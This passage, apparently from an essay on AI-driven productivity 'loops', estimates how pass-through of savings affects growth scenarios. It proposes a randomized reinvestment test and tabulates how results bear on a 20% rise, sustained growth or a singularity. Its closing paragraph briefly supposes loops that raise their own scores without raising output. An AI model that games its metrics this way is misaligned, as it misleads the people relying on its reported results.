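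Pass-through changes these numbers a lot. If half of the gain reaches output, the tenfold saving has to cover 32 percent of the economy instead of 19. The 25 percent saving would then fall short even at full coverage, which would raise output by only 17 percent. For a decade of 10 percent growth, with ordinary growth continuing, the coverage needed at a tenfold saving rises from 59 to 77 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey covers all uses of AI, mostly before firms had loops, so it is weak evidence about pass-through from loops.

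A firm could test reinvestment by letting a random half of its branches spend their savings on new loops, while the others return the money to head office. It would then measure the lasting saving per dollar from each new batch of loops. If that return kept rising, and cheaper computing or a new model didn't explain the rise, the result would be evidence for a singularity.

The table shows how each result would change the case for loops at each bar.

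| Result | One-time rise of 20% | Ten years of 10% growth | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting rate transfer between distant processes, above the threshold | Raises | Raises | Raises strongly |
| Rate transfer that fades after a head start | Raises slightly | Raises slightly | Unchanged |
| Level transfer only | Raises | Raises slightly | Unchanged |
| No rate transfer, even in a portfolio of 100 | Unchanged | Lowers slightly | Lowers strongly |
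| Tenfold savings on 60% of costs, with full pass-through | Raises strongly | Raises strongly | Unchanged |
| Low pass-through that doesn't improve with time | Lowers strongly | Lowers strongly | Lowers |
| Returns on reinvested savings that keep rising | Raises | Raises | Raises |
| Faster progress only after a new general model | Raises | Raises | Unchanged |

The last row is easy to misread. A better general model would make loops cheaper and more effective, so it would make both lower bars easier to reach even without any transfer between loops. But it wouldn't show whether the loops could speed one another up, and much of any transformation would be due to the general model.

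Low pass-through is evidence against a singularity because reinvestment depends on real savings. Loops that raise their own scores without raising output don't produce savings to fund more loops, even if they learn from each other very quickly.
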